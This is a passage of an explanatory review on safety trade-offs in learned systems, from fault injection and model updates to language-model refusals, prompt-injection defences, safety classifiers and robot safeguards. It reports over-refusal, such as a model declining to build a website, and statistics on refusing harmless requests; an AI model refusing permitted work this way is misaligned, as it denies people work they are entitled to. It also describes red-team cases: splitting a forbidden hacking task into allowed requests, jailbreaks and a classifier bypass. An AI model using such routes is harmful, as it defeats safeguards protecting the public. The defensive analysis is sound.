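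The software check works badly on planning and control because correct commands sometimes change suddenly. If a child runs into the road, a hard-braking command looks like an error, and the check may replace it with an average of earlier commands. False alarms caused over 94 per cent of the protection failures in two control modules. They also increased the planning time from 35 to 106 milliseconds because the system repeated correct work.

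On a simulated drone, VAP reduced mission failures from 12.2 per cent to none and shortened endurance by 0.7 per cent. Saving and restoring the full state prevented failures too, but the drone had to fly more slowly to react in time, which cut its endurance by 38 per cent. Using three voting computers shortened endurance by only 3.8 per cent, a far smaller penalty than in the car.

The zeros in the table mean that no injected fault got through, which does not prove that none can. If a test injects 1,000 faults and none gets through, the true rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. Wan and colleagues also assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, and injected only bit flips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which used over three million simulator hours to study a commercial graphics processor, found that faults can also turn results into zeros, infinities or invalid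 numbers. Single flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors.

Newer tests target more damaging faults. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) searches for the most harmful bits to flip in a driving network's weights and the most harmful moments to flip them. *FaultGene* (2026) tests driving software running on real computing hardware against processor faults, delayed sensor data and misaligned sensors.

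In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in agents that use a slow language model to plan and a smaller, faster network, the controller, to act. The planner was far more sensitive to errors. In Minecraft, a computer game, success collapsed when about 2 in 100 million bits in the planner's calculations were wrong, but the controller tolerated error rates up to about 1 in 10,000. One wrong plan can misdirect hundreds of actions, whereas the controller can correct a wrong action at the next step. Engineers therefore can't assume that control always needs the strongest protection.

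Xie and colleagues used the controller's tolerance of errors to save energy. Lowering a processor's voltage reduces its power use but causes more errors, and too many errors waste energy because the agent takes longer to finish. Their design sets implausibly large results to zero and transforms the planner's weights so that errors affect the planner less. It lowers the controller's voltage when a small network predicts that many actions will look equally good. The design saved an average of 40.6 per cent of the computing energy without reducing task success.

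The voltage rule makes the processor less reliable when the agent is unsure what to do. This suits Minecraft, where an unsure agent is often just looking for a tree. But a delivery robot may be unsure because it can't tell whether the shape ahead is a person, and an error at that moment could injure someone.

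## What breaks when a learned system is updated?

An updated model usually gets some cases wrong that the old model got right, even if it is more accurate overall. People and software that adapted to the old model then encounter unfamiliar errors, and a safety proof for the old model may not hold for the new one.

### Counting negative flips

The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose engineers replace the delivery robot's perception network, and accuracy on 1,000 test images rises from 90 to 92 per cent. The new network makes 80 errors. The NFR is zero if all 80 are among the 100 images that the old network also got wrong, and 8 per cent if they are all among the 900 that it got right. If the two networks err independently, the new one gets 8 per cent of those 900 wrong, so the NFR is 0.9 × 0.08 = 7.2 per cent.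 The engineers can't tell from the two accuracy figures which of these has happened.

In practice, networks trained on the same data share many errors. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same small network twice on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random starting point. The negative flip rate was 6.4 per cent, about 30 per cent of the rate expected if the errors were independent. Two copies of a larger network were equally accurate, at 78.3 per cent, but differed on 10.4 per cent of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2 per cent of the images without improving overall accuracy.

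### People and software adapt to errors

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues had people work through 150 rounds with advice from a classifier. At the 75th round they replaced the classifier, which was 80 per cent accurate, with one that was 85 per cent accurate. Teams did better after the update if the new classifier's errors were compatible with the old one's, but worse if the update introduced new kinds of error.

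Suppose a remote operator supervises the delivery robot and has learned that its perception fails in dim corridors, which make up 20 of every 100 cases. The operator checks those 20 and trusts the rest, so the team gets all 100 right. An update reduces the errors from 20 to 15, but they now occur in bright corridors with glass walls. The operator keeps checking the dim corridors, so the team gets only 85 right. If the 15 errors had been in dim corridors, the team would still get all 100 right.

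Bansal and colleagues also retrained models with a penalty for new mistakes and found that greater compatibility could reduce accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts such a penalty to each user. One version improved the trade-off by 72 per cent for one group of users but worsened it by 21 per cent for another.

Software can depend on errors too. Suppose the old network overestimates distances by 10 centimetres, and the route planner's programmers subtract 10 centimetres to compensate. With a new network that lacks this bias, the planner will underestimate distances by 10 centimetres. Testing the network alone would not reveal the problem, because its estimates have improved.

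### Training the new model to agree with the old one

Yan and colleagues add a second term to the usual training loss. For each training image, it measures how far the new model's output is from the old model's, and gives more weight to images that the old model got right:

L = L_label + λ · Σ (α + β · 1[old model right]) · ½‖f_new − f_old‖².

L_label is the ordinary loss, f is the list of scores a model gives the possible labels, and the bracket equals 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. The experiments used α = 1 and β = 5, so agreement with the old model counts six times as much where that model was right as where it was wrong. The small network's negative flip rate fell from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while its error rate rose from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Training requires the old model's output for every image, but the finished model is no slower.

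The choice of both weights affects the results. With α = 0, the new model imitated the old one only where the old one was right, and the flip rate was 5.25 per cent. Yan and colleagues suggest that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images before it can avoid flips. With β = 20, the flip rate rose to 6.94 per cent and the error rate to 33.55 per cent.

The extra term reduces the new model's accuracy more when the update brings a larger improvement. Moving to a larger network lowered the error rate by 4.4 points without the term and by 3.7 with it. When both the network and the amount of training data changed, the term cut flips from 3.56 to 2.44 per cent but lost about 4 points of accuracy, more than a third of the improvement achieved without it.

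Most of these flips are avoidable, though. Yan and colleagues also averaged the outputs of 16 networks for the old model and 16 others for the new one, which cut the flip rate to 1.7 per cent and the error rate to 26 per cent. The two groups had only the training data in common, so many of the earlier flips must have come from chance differences between training runs. Running 16 networks for every image usually takes too much computation, but the result suggests that this part of the conflict comes from the method.

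### Mixing the weights

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, found a cheaper remedy for models that engineers update with more data. They continue training from the old model's weights θ_old to get θ_new, and then average the two:

θ = s·θ_old + (1 − s)·θ_new.

As s rises from 0, flips fall steadily, but accuracy hardly changes at first. At s = 1 the result is the old model, with no flips and no improvement. On a set of requests to a voice assistant, ordinary retraining raised accuracy from 81.8 to 83.4 per cent, with a flip rate of 3.3 per cent. The averaged model was just as accurate and had a flip rate of 1.4 per cent. Averaging does not lengthen training or slow the finished model. Engineers can also change s afterwards without retraining, for instance if users complain.

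The method needs two models whose weights are close together. When Schumann and colleagues trained a new model from the original starting point instead, it ended up three times as far from the old one, and mixtures of the two had low accuracy. Adding new categories also causes problems, because the old model was not trained on them. On a set of news articles with one new category, averaging produced no fewer flips than ordinary retraining.

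### Choosing between old and new answers

The owner of a large photo collection may want to update the stored labels without training anything. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, treat each correct label as unknown and calculate how probable each candidate is, given what every model so far has answered and how often each model errs. They change a stored label only if

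P(new label) / P(stored label) > c,

where c is how many times worse a negative flip is than a correction is good.

Suppose an image shows either an open corridor or a glass door, equally likely beforehand. An older model that is 90 per cent accurate answered "corridor", and a newer one that is 92 per cent accurate answers "door". The odds in favour of the door are (0.92/0.08) / (0.90/0.10), or about 1.3 to 1. The owner changes the label if c = 1 but keeps it if c = 10. If a third model, 93 per cent accurate, also answers "door", the odds rise to 17 to 1 and the owner changes the label even with c = 10.

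Träuble and colleagues simulated 16 successive updates on ImageNet. Always taking the newest model's answer gave a final accuracy of 79.2 per cent and an average negative flip rate of 6.05 per cent per update. Setting c = 10 lowered the final accuracy to 77.0 per cent and the average flip rate to 0.53 per cent. The calculation assumes that the models err independently, which is only roughly true.

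The rule can also save computing time, because the owner can run each new model on only the most doubtful tenth of the collection. A robot can't save time this way, because it sees a new image at every step and would have to run both the old and new models on each one.

### Protecting the old categories

Adding categories causes many flips because the updated model can assign images near the edge of an old category, such as "vacuum cleaner", to a new one, such as "robot lawnmower". *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) counters this by adding a constant k to the scores of all new categories during training and removing it afterwards. To classify a vacuum cleaner correctly during training, the model has to score "vacuum cleaner" more than k above "robot lawnmower" before k is added, so the old category keeps a wide margin.

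The constant alone makes the model worse at the new categories, so Ricci and colleagues also train the model to match two others: the old model and a separate new one trained on all categories without the constant. On ImageNet, going from 500 to 1,000 categories, the flip rate fell from 9.15 to 6.09 per cent and overall accuracy stayed at about 67 per cent. The method requires the extra step of training the separate new model.

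Each row below compares a method with ordinary replacement on the same test. The tests differ, so the rows don't rank the methods.

| Method | Negative flips (%) | Accuracy (%) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent training | 6.44 → 2.35 | 69.7 → 69.5 | Old model's output for each training image |
| Groups of 16 networks | 6.44 → 1.70 | 69.7 → 74.0 | About 16 times the computation |
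| Averaged weights | 3.3 → 1.4 | 83.4 → 83.4 | Almost none |
| Choice between answers, c = 10 | 6.05 → 0.53 per update | 79.2 → 77.0 | Old answers must be available |
| Margin-preserving training | 9.15 → 6.09 | 67.1 → 67.2 | One more model to train |

### New openings for an attacker

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) showed that negative flips also occur in robustness. An image is a robustness negative flip if no permitted change to it fools the old model but some permitted change fools the new one. The researchers count these flips by attacking each model separately, because a change that fools one may not fool the other.

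One study compared seven published image classifiers, all trained to resist attacks that change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Replacing a model with a more robust one made roughly 2 to 6 per cent of images newly vulnerable to attack, a change called a robustness negative flip. In one update, the share of images on which an attack succeeded fell from 41.55 to 40.65 per cent, as 7.2 per cent of images gained protection and 6.3 per cent lost it. The better average may offer little protection against an attacker who can choose the image, because they could pick one that has just become vulnerable.

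Accuracy, robustness and compatibility can conflict when a system is updated. Angioni and colleagues applied positive-congruent training to ten updates that had improved both accuracy and robustness, chosen because they caused the most robustness flips. The training reduced ordinary flips but made the models much less robust, because it uses unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack's success rate rose from 41 to 84 per cent.

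Their own method combines agreement between models with adversarial training. For each image, it searches for the permitted change z′ that makes the following loss largest, and then adjusts the model to reduce it:

γ·L(y, f(z′)) + α·D(f(z′), f_src(z′)) + β·1[old model right on z′]·D(f(z′), f_old(z′)).

D measures the difference between two models' outputs, and f_src is an existing, more robust model from which training starts. The γ term rewards correct answers, the α term keeps the robustness of f_src, and the β term keeps the old model's resistance where it had any. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

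| Average over ten updates (%) | Errors on unaltered images | Negative flips | Errors under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 12.1 | 2.9 | 39.2 | 4.9 |
| Positive-congruent training | 7.4 | 1.3 | 54.3 | 16.0 |
| The same, on attacked images | 9.5 | 1.7 | 43.6 | 7.1 |
| Angioni and colleagues' method | 10.4 | 1.9 | 39.5 | 4.7 |

The new method removes a third of the ordinary flips without much loss of robustness, but it hardly reduces robustness flips. It lowers their rate by an average of 0.18 percentage points, or about four of the 2,000 test images, and in one update the rate rose from 4 to 5 per cent.

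Angioni and colleagues also proved that a model trained with a limit on flips generally approaches the best model within that limit as fast as an ordinary model approaches the best model without it. The proof doesn't cover how much the limit reduces accuracy.

### An update can void a proof

A proof of stability or safety covers a particular closed loop. On polished tiles, the delivery robot rolls one and a half times as far as ordered. If nothing else disturbs it, its original controller, which orders exactly the remaining distance, keeps it within its safe set, from 2 metres short of the drop-off point to the line 1 metre past it. Suppose an update makes the controller order 1.2 times the remaining distance, to help on thick carpet. On the tiles, the robot then rolls 1.8 times the remaining distance, so the closed loop becomes

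x(k+1) = −0.8·x(k).

The robot still converges to the drop-off point, but if it starts 2 metres short, it now overshoots by 1.6 metres and crosses the line. The safe set has shrunk to −1.25 to 1. If the controller ordered 1.4 times the remaining distance, each swing would be wider than the last and the loop would be unstable.

Replacing the perception network can invalidate a safety proof even if the controller stays the same. If the proof assumes that the estimated position is off by at most 20 centimetres, it no longer holds for a network that is occasionally off by 40, even if that network is more accurate on average. Proofs about two networks also don't carry over to a network made by averaging their weights, because the result is a different network.

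Engineers can avoid some of this by proving safety for a range of controllers at the start. On the tiles, the stretch from −2 to 1 is forward invariant for every controller that orders a move of between none and all of the remaining distance, even if the fraction changes from push to push. An update that keeps the controller within those limits needs no new safety proof.

### Patch now or seek approval first?

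Security patches make the problem urgent. Suppose the patch is the authentication check, which blocks false positions but delays each reading by one push. That delay makes the original controller unstable on the tiles. Installing the patch at once could therefore cause a collision, but the robot stays open to attack if engineers wait for a new safety review.

If the review takes ten weeks and the chance of an attack is 2 per cent a week, there is an 18 per cent chance of an attack during the review. If the untested patch has a 1 per cent chance of causing equal harm, the engineers should install it now. If the chance of an attack is below about 0.1 per cent a week, they should wait. They seldom have good estimates of how likely an attack is or how likely the patch is to cause harm. They could also take the robot out of service, but that has its own drawbacks.

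Regulators differ on which updates need review. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates for road vehicles, requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects an approved system and, if it does, to seek an extension of the approval. The US Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't review changes to medical devices that only strengthen cybersecurity. Manufacturers can therefore release patches faster, but they must notice for themselves when a patch such as the robot's also changes the timing of the control loop.

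Leaving a system unchanged can also be dangerous. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the example of a delivery robot in a city that paints the edges of some pavements red. If the robot can no longer detect the edge, it may drive into traffic.

### Four types of change

Diemert and Weber classify the changes a system makes to itself at runtime according to their effect on its safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. Their example is a water heater that adjusts its own controller. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90 °C for over 2 seconds.

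- **Type 0** changes don't affect any safety-critical function. The heater can change its controller freely if an independent monitor closes a valve and cuts the power in time. The safety case must show that the changes can't interfere with the monitor.
- **Type I** changes affect safety, but engineers have defined every option in advance and shown it to be safe in all permitted conditions. The heater might choose among ten tested controller settings. The safety case must also show that it can't choose any other setting and that switching is safe.
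- **Type II** changes also come from a list fixed in advance, but some options are safe only under extra conditions. An aggressive setting might be safe only if the incoming water is fast and colder than 2 °C. The heater must collect evidence that this is so, add the condition to its safety case and be able to cope if the water warms up.
- **Type III** changes are not known in advance. The heater might retrain a neural network and test it in simulation before using it. The tests can miss a hazard, so the heater must keep watching for warning signs, such as more than a minute in the past hour spent within 5 per cent of the temperature limit.

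The safety case stays fixed for Types 0 and I and changes with the system for Types II and III. Type I can include infinitely many options, such as the delivery robot's range of controllers. The definition of Type II is awkward because each change may only add to the conditions. As worded, it excludes a heater that returns to its cautious setting when the water warms up, even though that is the safest thing the heater could do.

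The same distinctions help classify updates that engineers send out. A new voice for the delivery robot is Type 0 if the speech software can't slow the motors' computer. The authentication patch is not Type 0, even though its purpose is security, because it delays the controller's readings. A retrained perception network is closest to Type III, but engineers can test it for weeks before release, whereas the heater has to evaluate its new network on its own. Diemert and Weber offer the scheme as a concept and have not tested it on a real product.

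### A driving update that braked for nothing

In October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta, driver-assistance software that requires a person to supervise the car. Within hours, drivers reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. According to Tesla's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the update had caused a communication fault between two chips in the car's computer. Tesla returned cars to the previous version, disabled automatic emergency braking on some of them, and sent out a corrected version about two days after the original release. The recall covered 11,704 cars.

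US carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need government approval before such an update. An outside review might have caught the fault before release, but it could also have delayed the correction. Disabling emergency braking stopped the false alarms but also removed a protection that the cars had before the update.

### Regressions between versions of language models

Developers who build software on another company's language model face the same problem when that company updates the model. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of its answers to programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. A main reason was that the June version put formatting marks around the code. A person could ignore the marks, but a program that ran each reply as it arrived would fail, even if the code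 inside was correct.

Their original test of prime numbers seemed to show a worse decline, with accuracy falling from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime. Anyone who asked about a prime did encounter negative flips, but a test that also included composite numbers would have shown as many improvements.

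Engineers can reduce flips in language models with methods like those for image classifiers. In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small add-on that made an updated model agree more often with its predecessor. It cut negative flips by up to 40 per cent in an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2. Training the add-on requires access to the model's weights, so a customer who uses a model over the internet can only test each new version or stay with the old one for as long as the supplier keeps it running.

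## How do these conflicts appear in language models and the agents built on them?

A language model can refuse too many requests or too few. An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as email or a web browser, until it has finished a task. It can also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data. The delivery robot's notation still roughly applies. For an agent that manages someone's email, the state x is the inbox and the conversation so far, the action u is the next message or tool call, and the disturbance w is whatever other people send to that inbox.

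The analogy with control fails when designers try to define the safe set. The line in front of the glass door is in the same place for everybody, but whether a request is dangerous depends on who is asking and why. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the pathogen they want to protect people from. Designers also have no function f that predicts what will happen after the agent sends an email, so they can't construct a barrier function or prove forward invariance.

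Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes ten sessions in which testers from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, split a forbidden hacking task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four sessions ended with a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), though a second, weaker model had to supply the critical parts. Because developers have no safe set or model of the dynamics, they mostly rely on error rates measured on test prompts.

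### Refusing too much and too little

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". Researchers measure over-refusal with sets of harmless prompts that look risky, such as XSTest and OR-Bench. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared the over-refusal of 21 models with their harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that they carry out. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26 to 40.70 per cent, and the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). A model that refuses many harmless requests is therefore not necessarily safer.

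This result doesn't rule out a trade-off within each model. Models differ in how cautious they are, but also in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that distinguishes them well can make few errors of either kind. The trade-off shows when developers make the same model more cautious. Anthropic tested four models with and without the standing instructions of its consumer app, which include safety rules:

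| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, without → with instructions (%) | Harmless requests refused, without → with instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 → 99.53 | 0 → 0.34 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 → 99.54 | 0.01 → 0.59 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 → 98.54 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 → 99.20 | 0.59 → 1.54 |

The instructions made all four models safer and also made them refuse more harmless requests. Because most real requests are harmless, even a small rise in the refusal rate can cause many unnecessary refusals. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the rates for Fable 5.1 hold, the instructions would prevent 49 harmful answers per million requests and cause about 3,400 unnecessary refusals, or about 70 for each harmful answer prevented. The real number of refusals is probably lower, because Anthropic's harmless test prompts all concern sensitive subjects.

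Choosing a better model can matter more than choosing a level of caution. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether Claude models would screen biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 82.8 per cent of the toxins and 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 declined 76.4 and 6.6 per cent, respectively. Only the difference between the two models on harmless sequences is too large to be due to chance. Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence. A refusal does not prove that the model recognised a toxin.

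Over-refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected harmless prompts close to the boundary between what models accept and what they refuse. Llama 2 models had refused relatively few of the ordinary OR-Bench prompts but refused far more of these. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that one audio model, Qwen3-Omni, refused 48.80 per cent of harmless spoken requests. A model may also accept a request and then refuse the same request in slightly different words. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) examines this problem, which most over-refusal benchmarks miss because they judge each prompt separately.

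### Does safety training make models reason worse?

Some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers who train such a model to refuse harmful requests can weaken its reasoning, an effect that researchers call the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it using the change

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

where J is the model's score on reasoning tasks, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards. If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop.

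*Safety Tax* (2025) measured how much safety training reduces reasoning accuracy by training s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on two sets of safety examples. Training on SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning before the answer, reduced average reasoning accuracy by 7.09 per cent. Training on DirectRefusal, whose examples contain almost immediate refusals, reduced it by 30.91 per cent but made the model safer than SafeChain did. DirectRefusal also lowered two other models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by about 15 points.

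*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea of a safety tax to the dispute over accuracy and robustness in image classifiers, and defines the loss as inevitable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) challenges the claim that it is inevitable. Developers usually take safety examples from another model or from people, so training also pushes the model towards an unfamiliar way of reasoning. When the researchers rewrote the examples to match the model's own way of reasoning, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 per cent higher than after ordinary training on DirectRefusal, and the model stayed as safe. Examples further from the model's own style harmed its reasoning more.

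Much of the tax therefore seems to come from the training data. But the 30.2 per cent gain is measured against ordinary safety training, which itself caused the damage, so it does not show that Δ has reached zero.

### Instructions hidden in the data

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. A language model receives its user's request and the data it works on as the same kind of text, so it may follow instructions in either. By contrast, false position readings could not give the delivery robot a new destination.

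Many researchers test defences on AgentDojo, a simulated office with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, by the count in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports how many user tasks an agent running on GPT-4o completed while under attack:

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9 |
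| Repeating the user's request after the data | 69.9 |
| Marking the untrusted text (spotlighting) | 66.2 |
| Filtering with a detector | 32.0 |

Repeating the request and marking the text both helped the agent finish more tasks, because it was less likely to abandon the user's task for the attacker's. The detector nearly halved the number of completed tasks. When a filter withholds a suspicious document, the agent loses the information it needed from that document. An agent may complete few tasks because attackers took it over or because it merely stopped, which is much less harmful, so engineers can't rank these defences by task completion alone.

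Some of the failures result from flaws in the benchmark. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to pay a bill, but the attack overwrites the bill's text, so no defence could recover the amount.

Filters also make mistakes when nobody is attacking. *PromptArmor* (2025), a filtering defence, therefore reports both the share of clean data it wrongly flags and the share of attacks it misses. Small error rates add up over a long task. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of clean documents and an agent needs 20 of them for each task, the agent loses at least one document in about 18 per cent of tasks.

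The alternative to filtering is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Developers can do this in training, as in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) and *SecPO* (2026), which put untrusted data in a separate message type and train the model not to follow instructions there. Training need not reduce task completion at first. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to stick to its original instructions and tested it on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Training on good examples raised task completion from 24.9 to 31.8 per cent and cut successful attacks from 4.2 to 0.9 per cent. A second round, which used pairs of better and worse answers, stopped the remaining attacks but lowered completion to 28.2 per cent. This trade-off is uncertain, because so few successful attacks were left after the first round and the error ranges for completion overlap.

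Developers can also split the agent into two models. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one model reads the untrusted data and passes short hints to a second model. The second model sees only the user's request and these hints, and only it may take important actions. A detector checks every hint. This design keeps more information than a filter that withholds whole documents, and leaves an attacker much less room for an injection. Its security still depends on the assumption that no short injection can both evade the detector and mislead the second model.

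In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published a stricter defence, CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted data, so that the data can't change the program's steps. It completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with a security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. That loss of 7 percentage points is far smaller than the detector's 29, although the two tests used different conditions. Part of the loss is hard to avoid because some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in the data, as when a user asks it to do whatever a colleague's email says.

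### Classifiers that screen the conversation

Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and use a separate classifier to screen its inputs and outputs. Anthropic first published such a system in 2025 to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

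The average error rate greatly understates the effect on specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05 per cent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a harder test. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, so developers could reduce refusals by paying for more computation.

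*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first introduced an "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. It was more robust than the earlier design but used 50% more compute. The researchers then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, which passes on only suspicious conversations. A false alarm at this first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal.

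Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, a probe needs about 377,000 operations (2 × 46 × 4,096) for each word fragment, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found / attempts | Share of real traffic refused (%) |
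|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050 |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. Across all three, testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older design's rate. The reduction in computation is much larger and much more certain than the reduction in vulnerabilities.

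### Better classifiers or looser rules?

Anthropic answers complaints about refusals by pointing to better methods. Its headline figure is an 87 per cent fall in the refusal rate, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The like-for-like fall is about a third, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073 per cent of traffic. The last step in the new design reduced the computation needed but raised the refusal rate from 0.036 to 0.050 per cent.

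The figures for Fable 5 are harder to interpret. Anthropic released it in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, because a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, after rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported about 85 per cent fewer queries redirected this way. The first version blocked so much that many improvements were easy to make, and the announcement includes no figure for how many harmful requests the new one misses.

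Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company also deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that were unlikely to do harm. This safety margin works like the 40 centimetres that the delivery robot keeps clear in case its wheels slip. In June, Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

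By September, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from its cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company attributes part of this reduction to a rule change that lets the model search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic achieved that part by accepting more risk, while the rest may come from better safeguards.

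With the consumer app's instructions, Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests as safely as Fable 5 and refused fewer harmless ones (0.34 per cent, down from 0.59 per cent). Without those instructions, it handled harmful requests less safely than Fable 5.

Refusals also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

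### Different limits for different users

Tiered access gives trusted users looser safeguards than the public. Suppose one in a thousand people who ask for exploit code is an attacker. Refusing everyone turns away 999 defenders for every attacker. If vetting reduces the share of attackers to one in 100,000, a company may reasonably allow the same request from vetted users.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and redirects riskier cybersecurity and biology requests to older models. Mythos 5.1 has identical weights but looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted organisations can use it. Comparing the two therefore gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent.

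OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its risk framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public version can review code and fix flaws but refuses to write exploits that demonstrate them, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

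Tiered access reduces the conflict only for people who pass the vetting. At release, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, so a hospital's security team in another country had to use the restricted version. Tiered access also makes vetted accounts more attractive to steal.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots. Unlike a language model, a robot arm has a position, so engineers can state how far it must stay from a vase. But the model learns from examples and contains no such rule.

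Engineers can add safety measures during training or while the robot runs. *VLSA* (2025) criticises an earlier method, SafeVLA, for relying on training penalties, which discourage collisions but set no firm limit. Its own system, AEGIS, adds a safety filter that corrects the model's actions as the robot runs. These corrections can leave the arm in a position the model did not plan for, and the deviations accumulate over a long task.

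*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the constraint earlier, while the model is still generating its movements, so that the rest of the plan can adapt. On a long task, putting two groceries in a basket, the robot succeeded in 84 and 90 per cent of runs at two safety levels, compared with 76 and 48 per cent with AEGIS. The newer method did worse than AEGIS on one task where an obstacle forced the arm into an unusual posture.

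A low collision rate can be misleading, because a robot that fails early never reaches the later obstacles. *VLA-Stem* (2026) found that such failures accounted for some of the *VLSA* system's low collision rate with moving obstacles. A better measure is the share of runs in which the robot finishes the task without a collision. *VLA-Stem*'s own method uses the model's planned movement as a guide and adjusts it to nearby obstacles. It did best on that measure in the settings tested, and it did not reduce success in any of three settings without obstacles.

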